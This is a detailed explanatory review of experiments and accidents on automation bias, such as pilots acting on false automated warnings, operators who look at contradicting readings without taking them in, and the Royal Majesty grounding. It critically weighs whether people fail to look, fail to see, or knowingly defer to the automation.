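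These statements are not conclusive, because the pilots made them after the flight, when they had time to think and a recent briefing to draw on. They may have given the textbook answer while still feeling that anyone would have done the same in the cockpit. They may also have started a practised emergency response before weighing anything. In that case, the statements would show that the pilots disapproved of the action on reflection, not that they had trusted the computer too much at the time.

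The objection is weaker for the electronic checklist. Shutting down the wrong engine is not a precaution, however urgent the emergency, because it leaves the crew without the better engine's thrust and dependent on the failing one.

### Time pressure and conflicting information

The false-fire experiment cannot show whether pilots would have acted the same way on a warning from a person. Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007) varied the source of the first information in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, using an automated system in some cases and another source in others. They gave 93 regional airline pilots six scenarios, in which the pilots opened items of information until they reached a diagnosis and a decision.

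The source made no difference to any of the measures, which surprised the researchers. This counts against the idea that pilots give special authority to what a computer tells them. However, the experiment did not directly test the false-fire result. The pilots in 2007 were explicitly asked to gather information for a diagnosis, which encouraged the search that an automated warning might otherwise cut short.

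Pilots who had to hurry searched less thoroughly and diagnosed the problem less accurately, especially when information conflicted. In her 2009 paper, Mosier reports that when indications disagreed, pilots generally took longer, opened more items and double-checked more of them, but under time pressure they tended to miss relevant information.

These pilots therefore responded sensibly to a conflict once they had found it, which makes it less likely that professionals routinely see contradictory readings and ignore them. The pilots in the false-fire study may never have noticed a conflict, because they could shut down the engine without opening or reading anything else, whereas the 2007 task made pilots look before they decided.

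The pilots also could not tell from their own confidence whether they had looked at enough information. Mosier and colleagues found that confidence in a diagnosis was unrelated to its accuracy, and that pilots who had consulted less information were more confident. This may be because pilots who feel sure stop looking, or because those who keep looking find complications that make them less sure.

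## Not looking, not seeing, or setting aside: what happens before a commission error

The pilots who shut down an engine in response to a false fire message may not have looked at the other engine indications, may have looked at them without noticing what they showed, or may have noticed and discounted it. Each possibility would leave different evidence of what happened before the shutdown.

| What the operator did | Readings consulted before acting | What the operator can report just afterwards | Effect of making the operator read and understand both sources |
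|---|---|---|---|
| Did not look | Some necessary ones missing | Nothing about the missing ones | Errors disappear |
| Looked without seeing | All the necessary ones | A wrong value, or none | Errors disappear |
| Discounted the reading | All the necessary ones | The correct value | Errors remain |

Skitka used written scenarios to test the last column, which separates discounting from the other two lapses. A group in Berlin later tested the other columns with a computer log and a questionnaire.

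### Both sources on the page

In three studies in her NASA report, Skitka tested which source students would follow when they didn't have to look for information. Students read about an emergency in which a computer and the gauges disagreed, and answered questions to show that they understood what each source recommended. They then repeatedly chose which source to follow, while Skitka varied how reliable each one was and how risky a mistake would be. A habit of discounting gauges in favour of computers should have appeared here, because no student could overlook the gauges.

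Seventy students judged the aircraft scenario, in which the computer indicated a problem with engine 1 and the gauges indicated a problem with engine 2. They might have to say which engine they would turn off if the computer was right 50% of the time, the gauges were right 80% of the time, and the nearest airport was far away. Another 69 students imagined driving home late at night in a new car whose computer and gauges gave conflicting indications of whether the engine was overheating. Another 61 played a nuclear plant shift supervisor who had conflicting information about the temperature of the reactor core.

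Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. We can use the means and standard deviations in her report to estimate the share of choices that followed the computer, with a margin of error.

| Scenario | Students | Mean score | Choices that followed the computer | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 70 | 0.01 | 50.5% | ±4 points |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | 49.5% | ±6 points |
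| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 | 52% | ±8 points |

These averages are consistent with a slight preference for computers, but not a large one. In the aircraft study, students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the airport made no difference. When the two sources were equally reliable, students chose the computer more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

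The report gives the highest reliability in these studies as 99% in some places and 90% in others. The description of the procedure gives 90%, which is probably right. The error would not affect the averages much, because the computer and the gauges had the same range. The report also states that students in the nuclear study made 18 choices, but the study's design, with two reliabilities for each source and two levels of risk, produces only eight.

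An average of zero can hide people with opposite preferences. In the aircraft study, the most common individual scores were −0.33 and 0.33, which Skitka takes as a sign that some students systematically favoured the computer and others the gauges. But these are the scores we would expect from students with a milder preference, who followed the more reliable source and favoured the computer or the gauges only in ties. In six of the 18 choices the two sources were equally reliable, in six the computer was more reliable, and in six the gauges were. A student who followed the more reliable source and sided with the computer in every tie would choose the computer 12 times and the gauges six times, which gives a score of 0.33. Siding with the gauges in every tie gives −0.33.

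Skitka looked for personality traits behind these preferences and found one weak correlation in each study, with closed-mindedness in the aircraft study, intolerance of ambiguity in the car study and a liking for order in the nuclear study. Because the trait was different each time, she drew no conclusion about who is prone to follow computers.

### A preference for doing something

In the car and nuclear studies, half the students read that the computer reported a fault and the gauges showed nothing wrong. The other half read the reverse. The averages were near zero because the two halves had strong but opposite preferences. In the nuclear study, the mean score was 0.36 when the computer indicated that a shutdown was needed and −0.38 when the gauges did. In both cases, just over two-thirds of the choices favored the source that indicated a shutdown.

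This preference varied with the consequences. In a safe neighbourhood, the drivers tended to pull over even when the less reliable source reported the fault. In a dangerous one, they showed no preference for stopping or driving on. For the plant supervisors, Skitka varied the risk of doing nothing by changing whether an overheating core could release harmful radioactivity. They leaned towards a shutdown in both cases, but much more strongly when it could. The aircraft scenario could not reveal such a preference, because both sources told the pilot to shut down an engine.

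Skitka calls this an action bias and concludes that people decide less rationally than many suppose. That seems too harsh, because her standard of rationality is to follow the more reliable source, which leaves out the costs of being wrong. Suppose that gauges with a reliability of 80% indicate an overheating core, while a computer with a reliability of 90% reports that all is well. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand, and the two sources err independently, the odds that the core is overheating are

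(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 4/9

which is a probability of about 31%. A supervisor who cuts off the electricity for a few hours to avoid a 31% chance of a radioactive release is not being irrational. Real cores overheat far less often than this calculation assumes, which would lower the figure, but the students had no information about that. Their weaker preference for a shutdown when nobody's health was at risk is harder to defend.

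The car scenario suggests that people favour acting when it is safe. This preference may also explain some of the errors in the Skitka experiment with the joystick and gauges, where pressing an unnecessary button had no serious consequences. Some students may have seen that a gauge was normal and pressed the button anyway because they felt it could do no harm, not because they trusted the computer over the gauge.

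### What the scenarios cannot rule out

Skitka reasons that if people show no preference for the computer over an equally noticeable source, those who follow a wrong directive in a busy task must have failed to look at anything else. She calls this explanation "short-circuited analysis". She reaches it by ruling out one alternative, that people check other sources and discount what they find. She does not consider that people might look at a display without taking in what it shows. Her comprehension questions made students both look at the gauge reading and take it in, so the scenarios cannot show which of these two steps fails when people make errors in a cockpit.

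The case against discounting is also weaker than it looks, because the choices were hypothetical and mistakes had no consequences for the students. They had no target to track, no alarm and no time limit. A person who weighs two sources sensibly under those conditions may still side with the computer when there are four other things to do.

The stated reliabilities are a bigger problem. Only two percentages and a risk changed from one question to the next, which strongly encourages people to compare the percentages. Operators seldom have such figures. If they discount gauges at work, it may well be because they overestimate the computer's reliability, and a scenario that states the reliability prevents that mistake.

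### A log of every reading

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested the three explanations with people who had to find the evidence themselves. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

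The display hid each tank level, flow rate and history graph until the student clicked on it, then showed it for ten seconds, so the computer could log every reading the student consulted before ordering a repair. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings each diagnosis required. Simple faults required two readings, moderately complex ones three or four, and the hardest two readings and two test interventions in the system.

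Of the 56 students, 42 had an aid that diagnosed faults and 14 worked without one. One version of the aid only diagnosed the fault, another also listed the necessary actions, and a third carried them out once the student agreed. All the students had trained for hours and passed a test on the faults. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid then correctly diagnosed 18 faults over three 40-minute blocks before it misdiagnosed one.

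Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid identified the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard. The three versions of the aid produced similar error rates.

Until that point, the students had seemed to check almost everything they needed to. On average, they opened 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this did not decline over the session. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues regard as a sensible way to save effort. They completed a slightly smaller share of the necessary steps when checking took more effort, 97.6% for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. With the most automated aid, they tended to skip the test interventions.

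Students who followed the wrong diagnosis and those who rejected it did not differ significantly in how many of the necessary readings they opened. If commission errors came from not looking, those who followed it should have opened fewer. Eleven of the 18 who followed it had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong. The other seven had not, but some of them may still have opened a reading that contradicted the aid.

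Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The two groups' reading times had not differed in the earlier blocks, so the students who missed the error were not simply faster in general.

Manzey and colleagues attribute most of these errors to looking without seeing. On their account, the students still made their routine checks but no longer paid attention to what the checks showed. The researchers compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking straight at because their attention is elsewhere.

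The reading times do not prove that the students failed to notice the contradiction. People slow down when they notice a conflict and try to resolve it, so a steady pace shows only that a student did not deliberate for long. A student who noticed an odd value and instantly dismissed it as a sensor fault would have moved on just as quickly. That assumption would have been plausible, since the simulation's faults included defective sensors. Manzey and colleagues consider it unlikely that students dismissed the readings, because the readings contradicted the aid unequivocally, but they concede that this experiment cannot rule it out.

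The students might also have seen the values and misunderstood them. Those without an aid had spent three more blocks diagnosing faults by hand, which may have made them better at interpreting readings. But in the last block the aided students also had to work by hand, and their diagnoses were no less accurate than at the start. They had diagnosed 81% to 86% of faults correctly in the first block, so a few of the 18 errors may be ordinary misdiagnoses.

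### Stopping the simulation to ask

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues had 88 students use the most automated version of the aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis. The students then answered a questionnaire about which readings they had opened and how the critical ones related to each other.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis.

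| What the log showed | What the student reported | Students |
|---|---|---|
| At least one necessary reading not opened | (the check was incomplete) | 6 |
| All necessary readings opened | The contradiction wrongly or not at all | 4 |
| All necessary readings opened | The contradiction correctly | 1 |

Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, when it had been much lower. Like the pilots who remembered fire indications that never appeared, they reported what they would have seen if the aid had been right. The fourth could not recall how two critical readings related, although the log showed that the student had opened both. The one student who knew about the contradiction could give no clear reason for following the aid.

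The questions were not too hard to answer, since only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked. Of the five who had opened everything and still followed the aid, four failed to do so.

The three students' answers about the nitrogen flow are good evidence that they never registered the true value. They may well have inferred the flow afterwards from the diagnosis they had just accepted, but they would have had little need to do so if they had registered a flow far below normal a moment earlier. The answers don't show whether the students took in nothing at all or perceived a normal value because they expected one.

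Knowing disregard explains one of the 11 errors here. With so few errors, the true share in this task could be anywhere from almost zero to about 40%. Across both experiments, 13 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had skipped a necessary reading, and the other 16 had not. The proportions vary across studies. Manzey and colleagues recount that in two earlier experiments with a similar task, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those who did had generally not checked it properly.

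### Trust and checking after an earlier failure

The second experiment also tested how experience with the aid affects errors. For half of the 88 students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before the final failure. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 20.4% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had.

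| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Errors without an earlier failure | Errors after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the difference was only one student, so the error counts provide little evidence about whether the protection lasts.

The checking data are better evidence that it does. In the long sessions, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, while the others opened 92.0%, and the gap lasted through all four blocks.

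Their trust followed a different pattern. Students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale, within a longer questionnaire that hid the question's purpose. Trust dropped sharply after an early failure, took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and never reached the level of the group that had not yet seen a failure. That group's trust rose over the first three blocks. When the aid finally failed, it fell to slightly below where it had started.

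The students who had seen an early failure trusted the aid more as the session went on, but they did not check it less. This fits Wickens's distinction between trust as an attitude and dependence as behaviour. It also counts against a simple version of the idea that errors come from too much trust, which predicts that checking will decline as trust returns.

### How the two sets of results fit together

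The scenarios and the Berlin experiments both indicate that it is rare for people to understand a contradicting reading and still side with the computer because it is a computer. The findings seem to differ on what happens instead. Skitka concluded that people fail to look, whereas most of the Berlin students who erred in the first experiment had looked at everything.

The disagreement is over Skitka's inference, not her data. Her students had to understand both sources before they chose, so her results are what we would expect whether errors arise from not looking, not seeing, or both. The results support the broader conclusion that people who have taken in both sources do not generally favour the computer.

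Which lapse is more common probably depends on the task. The Berlin students knew exactly which readings to open, had been warned to open them, and needed only a few clicks to do so, and most of them did. The false-fire study did not make checking part of the procedure in this way. No experiment has tested the difference directly, but not looking is probably more common where operators must decide for themselves whether to check, and looking without seeing probably becomes more important once checking is a habit.

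The results also limit what we can infer from other studies' records of which references people opened. Such a record can show that someone didn't check the automation, but opening a reference doesn't prove that they did. Lyell and colleagues note that people who verify less make more commission errors, and that some people err even after accessing enough information to see that the automation is wrong.

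An earlier finding suggests that discounting may be more common than these experiments indicate. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that, in earlier research by Skitka's group, people who believed computers had superior judgment were much more likely to follow recommendations that contradicted the available information. That information was easy to access, so failing to look is a less natural explanation. But believing in computers' judgment could also make people read the information less attentively.

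### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues, in *Philosophy & Technology*, divide automation bias into two forms according to what people do with contradicting evidence. In the weak form, a person follows an automated cue, or the absence of one, without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, the person is aware of that evidence and follows the cue anyway. Evidence counts as accessible if someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise the contradiction. Data that an operator could not reasonably be expected to reach, for instance because of an impossible workload, do not count.

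Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish failing to look from looking and then deferring to the machine, because they think the two are wrong for different reasons. They regard failing to look as negligence. An operator who looks and then defers has treated the machine's output as more credible than their own judgment simply because it came from the machine. They argue that this compromises the operator's autonomy and conflicts with the duty to exercise human judgment when the stakes are high.

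Looking at evidence without seeing what it shows fits neither the weak nor the strong form of automation bias well. The Berlin students who misreported the nitrogen flow had consulted the evidence, which rules out the weak form, but were not aware of what it showed, which rules out the strong form. The paper defines the strong form inconsistently, requiring awareness of the evidence in one place and only attention to it in another. Of the 11 errors in the second Berlin experiment, one counts as the strong form if awareness is required, and as many as five do if attention is enough. The moral argument depends on the narrower definition, because a student who never registered the low flow had formed no judgment of their own to surrender.

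Many people have the strong form in mind when they talk about automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, defines the term as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". Direct observations of such discounting are scarce, and Jovchevski and colleagues' examples are less clear than the case of the student who could report the contradiction.

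*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 trained pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and later with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate was correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a certain DNA test. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), a participant who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, the AI's advice corrected a participant's mistake.

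Jovchevski and colleagues interpreted the 38 cases as experts deferring to the AI despite their own correct judgment. But the researchers left two weeks between the two rounds to counteract learning effects. Few participants can have remembered their first estimate for a particular image, so the AI's estimate may not have contradicted anything they had in mind. Some of the 38 would also have changed their answer without any AI, because estimates by eye vary and a shift from 24% to 26% crosses the threshold. The number of such cases is unknown because the experiment had no group that made both rounds of estimates unaided.

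The effect of time pressure is equally hard to interpret. Experts made 19 such errors in 280 estimates both with and without a ten-second limit, but the wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. The hurried experts may have deferred more to the AI, or they may have examined the tissue less because they had less time, which would make this a failure to look.

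*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same data, measured how far participants moved their final estimates towards the AI's. If a person first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the person then settles on 30%, the advice has a weight of one half. The AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the person's own earlier one did, which is far from blind deference. Averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error, and Rosbach and colleagues cite research which suggests that giving sound advice a weight of about one half is generally rational. The participants' average error fell with the AI's help.

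In another example, participants recorded their own judgment just before they received advice. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, had people play a game in which they could give money to a stranger and hope to get more back. Each player first saw how the stranger had behaved in the past. Jovchevski and colleagues report that, among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when an AI recommended it. They report no significant effect when a human expert made the same recommendation.

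*Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbell and Grüzner, 2023) describes a version of the game in which the money triples when a player hands it over. A cooperative stranger returns half, or one and a half times the stake, so handing it over pays only if the chance of cooperation is above two-thirds. The researchers argue that following counterintuitive advice in this game indicates overtrust, since players had no experience to suggest that the advice was better than their own judgment.

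The players clearly had the contrary evidence in mind, which makes this a better example than the pathology study. But a stranger's past behaviour only hints at what the stranger will do next, while a gauge reading can show that a message is false. A player might reasonably have supposed the AI had spotted a pattern in the record. People gave the AI's advice more weight than an expert's, perhaps too much, but they did not overrule a source they knew to be right.

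Jovchevski and colleagues also mention the 2003 Iraq War, when US Patriot missile batteries fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators accepted the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect. This case also falls short of the strong form, because a person can know that a system is unreliable without having evidence that it is wrong about the aircraft it has just identified.

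The paper responds to the objection that the strong form may hardly exist. On this view, people seem unlikely to obey a machine they are sure is wrong, and experts who follow an AI against their own assessment may simply lack confidence in that assessment, in which case deferring is rational. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's performance warrants, however confident the user is. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy, knows that the AI's training data underrepresent people with irregular incomes like the applicant's, and still accepts its high-risk label.

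The loan officer does seem biased, so the example shows that low confidence does not excuse every act of deference. This supports the concept, but it does not show how often real people behave this way.

The closest recent candidate for the strong form comes from image labelling. *Turning Off Your Better Judgment* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2025) reports four studies in which 1,445 online workers classified images, a task so simple that people could do it perfectly without help. Substantial percentages of them still followed plainly wrong recommendations from an AI. An earlier report on this research, *TURNING OFF YOUR BETTER JUDGEMENT* (Liel and Zalmanson, 2023), covers three studies, in which workers followed wrong recommendations in between 8.8% and 26.5% of tasks. They were more likely to follow recommendations from an algorithm than identical ones from people.

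Liel and Zalmanson attribute part of the effect to discomfort at disagreeing with the AI. This suggests that some workers knowingly disregarded what they saw, because a worker who feels uneasy about disagreeing has presumably noticed the disagreement. However, a worker who accepted the label without really looking at the image would have given the same wrong answer. Workers followed the AI less when they thought their decisions had a high real-life impact, which could have made them look harder or made them more willing to contradict it. The rates of 8.8% to 26.5% are therefore an upper limit on how often these workers knowingly set aside what they saw.

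## How expectations decide what operators notice when automation does something unexpected

Three of the Berlin students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened the nitrogen reading, yet they reported the normal flow that the diagnosis implied, probably because their expectations altered what they took in. Expectations also affect where operators look in the first place. Operators look mostly at displays that tend to change, and at times when they expect a change. When an autopilot changes its own settings, the change may appear on a display that nobody has a reason to look at just then.

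An operator who expects a display to show new information looks at it more often. But an operator who is sure what it will show may not look, or may look and misread the value as the one they expected.

### Where the next glance goes

Since the 1960s, engineers have tried to predict where people look when they monitor several gauges. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, report that the rate at which a gauge changes proved a good predictor. Christopher Wickens later proposed a model with four factors, called SEEV after their initials. It treats the attraction of a display as a weighted sum:

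attraction = *s* × salience − *f* × effort + *x* × expectancy + *v* × value

- Salience is how strongly the display draws the eye, for instance by flashing or changing colour.
- Effort is the cost of shifting attention to it, which is higher for a display on another panel.
- Expectancy is how often new information appears there, which the model estimates from the rate of change.
- Value is how much the information matters to the task.

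The letters *s*, *f*, *x* and *v* are weights that set how much each factor counts.

The false engine-fire message shows how operators can overlook a gauge that contradicts an automated warning. The ratings below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 3, and all four weights are 1.

| Display | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire message | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
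| Flight instruments | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Gauge for the healthy engine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

If glances divide in proportion to attraction, the gauge gets 2 out of every 17. The chance that none of the pilot's next five glances falls on it is (15/17)⁵, or about 53%. A pilot who acts after five glances will therefore more often than not have missed the gauge, even though this pilot considers it as important as the message. If the pilot thinks the message has mostly settled the question, the value of the gauge might drop to 1, which reduces its attraction to zero, and the pilot never looks at it. In the model's terms, a cue could produce automation bias by lowering the apparent value of a check.

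The model predicts average behaviour well. Wickens, Sebok and Bzostek found a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and how pilots distributed their attention in a realistic 747 cockpit. In a simpler simulation, an extended version predicted how quickly and accurately pilots noticed changes of autopilot mode, with correlations above 0.95 across conditions. But individual pilots differ greatly. Mumaw and colleagues note that in some studies, one pilot spent at least twice as much time as another on the same display.

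They also criticize the model for leaving the main difference between good and poor monitors unexplained. Cockpit designers put the fastest-changing instruments directly in front of the pilot, so expectancy and effort largely favor the same displays, and salience varies little until an alert goes off. The difference must then lie mostly in value, which the model takes as given. Mumaw and colleagues derive value from the pilot's understanding of the current situation and of what should happen next. They interviewed ten highly experienced pilots and found that skilled monitoring meant comparing each indication with an expected reading. A pilot with a good understanding might check a display that seldom changes if it is due to change in the next minute, but has no such reason to look when the automation does something unplanned.

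### What 20 pilots looked at and what they reported

Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested this with an eye-tracker in an experiment published in 2007. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400, made a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with an experimenter acting as the second pilot (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*).

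A modern autopilot has many modes, such as holding an altitude or following a programmed descent, and short labels on the main flight display name the active ones. When a mode changes, a green box surrounds the new label for ten seconds. The researchers checked whether the pilot looked at the label within 20 seconds.

| How the mode changed | Changes the pilot did not look at |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected it | 34% |
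| By itself, as the pilot had reason to expect | 31% |
| By itself, when the pilot had less reason to expect it | 40% |

Pilots were less likely to look when a change surprised them, but only by nine percentage points. They missed almost a third of the changes they had reason to expect, and a similar share of those they had made themselves. Perhaps pilots who have just pressed a button feel sure what the label will show. That certainty would work against their habit of looking where they expect a change, which might explain why the three rates are so close.

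Pilots looked at false labels far more often than they reported them. Three times, the experimenters replaced a label with one that was wrong for that phase of the flight and left it there for several minutes. Eleven pilots looked at the first false label, ten at the second and ten at the third, but a pilot called out the error in only one of these 31 cases.

Mumaw and colleagues suggest that the pilots in the other 30 cases either did not take in the label or did not understand the mode well enough to see that it was wrong. But some may have noticed the wrong label, seen the aircraft flying normally and decided to say nothing, so one in 31 is the lowest possible rate of noticing.

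A second experiment gives more direct evidence that operators can rely on what they expect instead of reading the display. Mumaw and colleagues describe a study by Björklund and others in which six crews made 12 simulated flights from Amsterdam to London. Airline policy required pilots to look at each new mode label, verify it and call it out. They made 146 calls, and in 114 of them (78%) the pilot had not yet looked at the label. These pilots were apparently announcing the mode they expected. To a colleague, or to an investigator with the voice recording, these calls would have sounded like completed checks.

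Eye-tracking can underestimate or overestimate what pilots notice. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that pilots can detect some changes from the corner of the eye, and that their minds can wander while their eyes rest on a display. A pilot might notice the green box without looking straight at it, but reading the abbreviation inside would be harder.

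### An aircraft that does not descend

The same flight included an automation surprise of the kind that Sarter, Woods and Billings discuss in a 1997 handbook chapter. The 747's flight computer calculates where the aircraft should begin its descent. The aircraft starts down automatically at that point if it is in the vertical mode VNAV PTH, but stays level if it is in VNAV ALT. The experimenters arranged for the aircraft to be in VNAV ALT during the cruise.

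Only four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before the descent was due. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the VNAV ALT label and done nothing. The remaining seven either never looked at it or did so while the eye tracker was losing data. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why it had stayed level.

Mumaw had asked in slides whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan their displays poorly or because they lack knowledge of the system. Scanning was not the problem for at least nine of these 16 pilots. They had looked at the label, whether or not they took it in, but it did not change what they expected the aircraft to do. Looking more often would have helped them only if they had also known what the label implied.

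The label was also easy to disregard because VNAV ALT and VNAV PTH produce the same level flight during cruise. Nothing the aircraft did contradicted the pilot's expectation until it stayed level at the point where the pilot expected it to descend.

Mumaw and colleagues cite an experiment by Dehais and others in which pilots who noticed the automation behaving unexpectedly switched to short, searching glances across the displays. An unexpected event can still impair performance after people have noticed it. PsyPost's *Eye-tracking study shows how unexpected aviation events can disrupt a pilot's cockpit* describes an experiment by Kinney and O'Hare in which pilots flew with two simulated engine failures, only one of which they had been told about in the briefing. No pilot crashed after the announced failure, but only 54.5% landed safely after the unannounced one. The briefing gave pilots both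 a reason to watch the engine and time to prepare a response, so noticing explains only part of this difference.

### Making a contradicting reading fit

An operator may notice and understand a value that contradicts their original belief, yet still keep that belief. Confirmation bias makes them look harder for flaws in the new evidence than in the old. They may explain the reading away by finding a reason to discount it, such as a faulty sensor. They may also persist with a first diagnosis because each new reading, taken alone, seems too weak to overturn it.

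Researchers have measured some of these tendencies in people using automated aids and taken others from general research on decisions. The best evidence is that people perceive or remember what an aid led them to expect, as the Berlin students did. There is also some evidence that people judge an aid's suggestions less strictly than their own ideas. Several of Layton and colleagues' airline pilots did this when comparing the computer's route with one of their own, but that finding comes from a handful of people on one flight.

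Persistence with a plan is harder to isolate. Mumaw and colleagues describe an experiment by Reynal and others in which ten pilots flew an automated approach that they should have abandoned, and five continued to land. Those five spent less time looking at the navigation display than the other five. They may have stuck to their plan despite the evidence against it, or they may not have seen enough of that evidence to give it up.

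For the other tendencies, writers on automation mostly rely on studies of other kinds of judgment. In *Recommended Training Practices to Prepare Pilots to Cope With Information Conflicts*, Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt (2021) analysed 51 publications about decisions with conflicting information. They warn pilots about anchoring, giving most weight to the first piece of information, and about persisting with a failing course because of the effort already put in. They cite research with conflicting automated information for the preference for action that Skitka measured, but not for anchoring or persistence. Anchoring probably affects people who use automation too, but we can't infer how strongly from experiments on other tasks.

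Carroll and colleagues also report a finding by Chen and Li that is relevant to aids that stay silent. When one of several sources of information was missing, people responded much as they did when all the sources agreed. They seem to have assumed that the missing source would have confirmed the others.

The idea that operators deliberately explain away contradictory information has the least experimental support, and the second Berlin experiment produced only one possible case. Most examples come from accidents, where investigators have the operator's account of what they were thinking.

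### Displays that have to agree

Mosier argues that in an electronic cockpit, experience can make operators worse at recognising a reading that doesn't belong, though it ought to help. Early pilots judged height, distance and weather from many imperfect signs outside the window, and with practice they could recognise a good approach because it looked right. Such a judgment is correct if it matches the world, a standard Mosier calls correspondence.

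Electronic displays give precise figures, but a figure's meaning can depend on the mode. A pilot therefore has to check whether the settings, modes and readings are consistent with one another and with the phase of flight. Mosier calls this consistency "coherence". Checking for it requires step-by-step comparison, and a single inconsistent detail can make the whole assessment wrong.

Her clearest example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. Investigators believed that the crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which "−33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of about 145 knots, a 3.3-degree path requires only about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft descended almost four times as fast as intended and hit a mountain. The two set-ups look very similar in the cockpit. A pilot who glances at the number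 sees a familiar 33 and can notice the mistake only by checking the mode as well.

Mosier's claim that experience makes this worse rests largely on the pilots who remembered fire indications that never appeared. Other evidence suggests the claim does not hold generally. Mumaw and colleagues cite a study by Khoo and Mosier in which more experienced airline pilots used a wider range of information to handle an abnormal situation. Mosier also reports that pilots, by their own accounts of incidents, tended to cross-check indicators when equipment failed and to rely on quick recognition for traffic problems in good visibility.

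Experienced pilots compare displays carefully once they know something is wrong. The danger Mosier describes arises mainly before then, when the situation looks familiar and nothing prompts a comparison. This fits the 747 experiment, in which half the pilots looked at a false label and almost nobody questioned it.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The official account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

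The error began less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda, when the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and heading and could not account for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways. The receiver chirped for one second and then displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small characters on a screen in the chart room behind the bridge. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark.

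For the rest of the voyage, the autopilot steered by the estimated position, and the radar map showed the ship on its planned track. The ship drifted about 17 miles in roughly 33 hours, or about half a mile per hour, too little to notice easily from one hourly position to the next.

| When | Sign | What it was | The officers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 9 June | "SOL" and "DR" on the GPS screen | A warning that the position was an estimate | All the watch officers said they had not seen it |
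| 10 June, 18:45 | A buoy on the radar | A buoy marking a wreck far to the west of the route | The chief officer took it for the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes |
| About 20:30 | A yellow light, then high red lights | The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
| By 21:45 | The next buoy did not appear | The ship was nowhere near it | The second officer told the master that he had seen it |
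| After 22:10 | Blue and white water ahead | Probably waves breaking over a shoal | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing |

The officers copied the ship's coordinates from the GPS screen onto a chart every hour. They knew what the two abbreviations in the warning beside the coordinates meant, which suggests they looked at the screen some thirty times without taking the warning in.

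The chief officer's mistake was easier to make because a buoy appeared on the radar at about the time, bearing and distance he expected, and its echo matched the position on the electronic map. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The coincidence seemed to confirm the ship's course, when the buoy was actually a sign that the ship had strayed from it.

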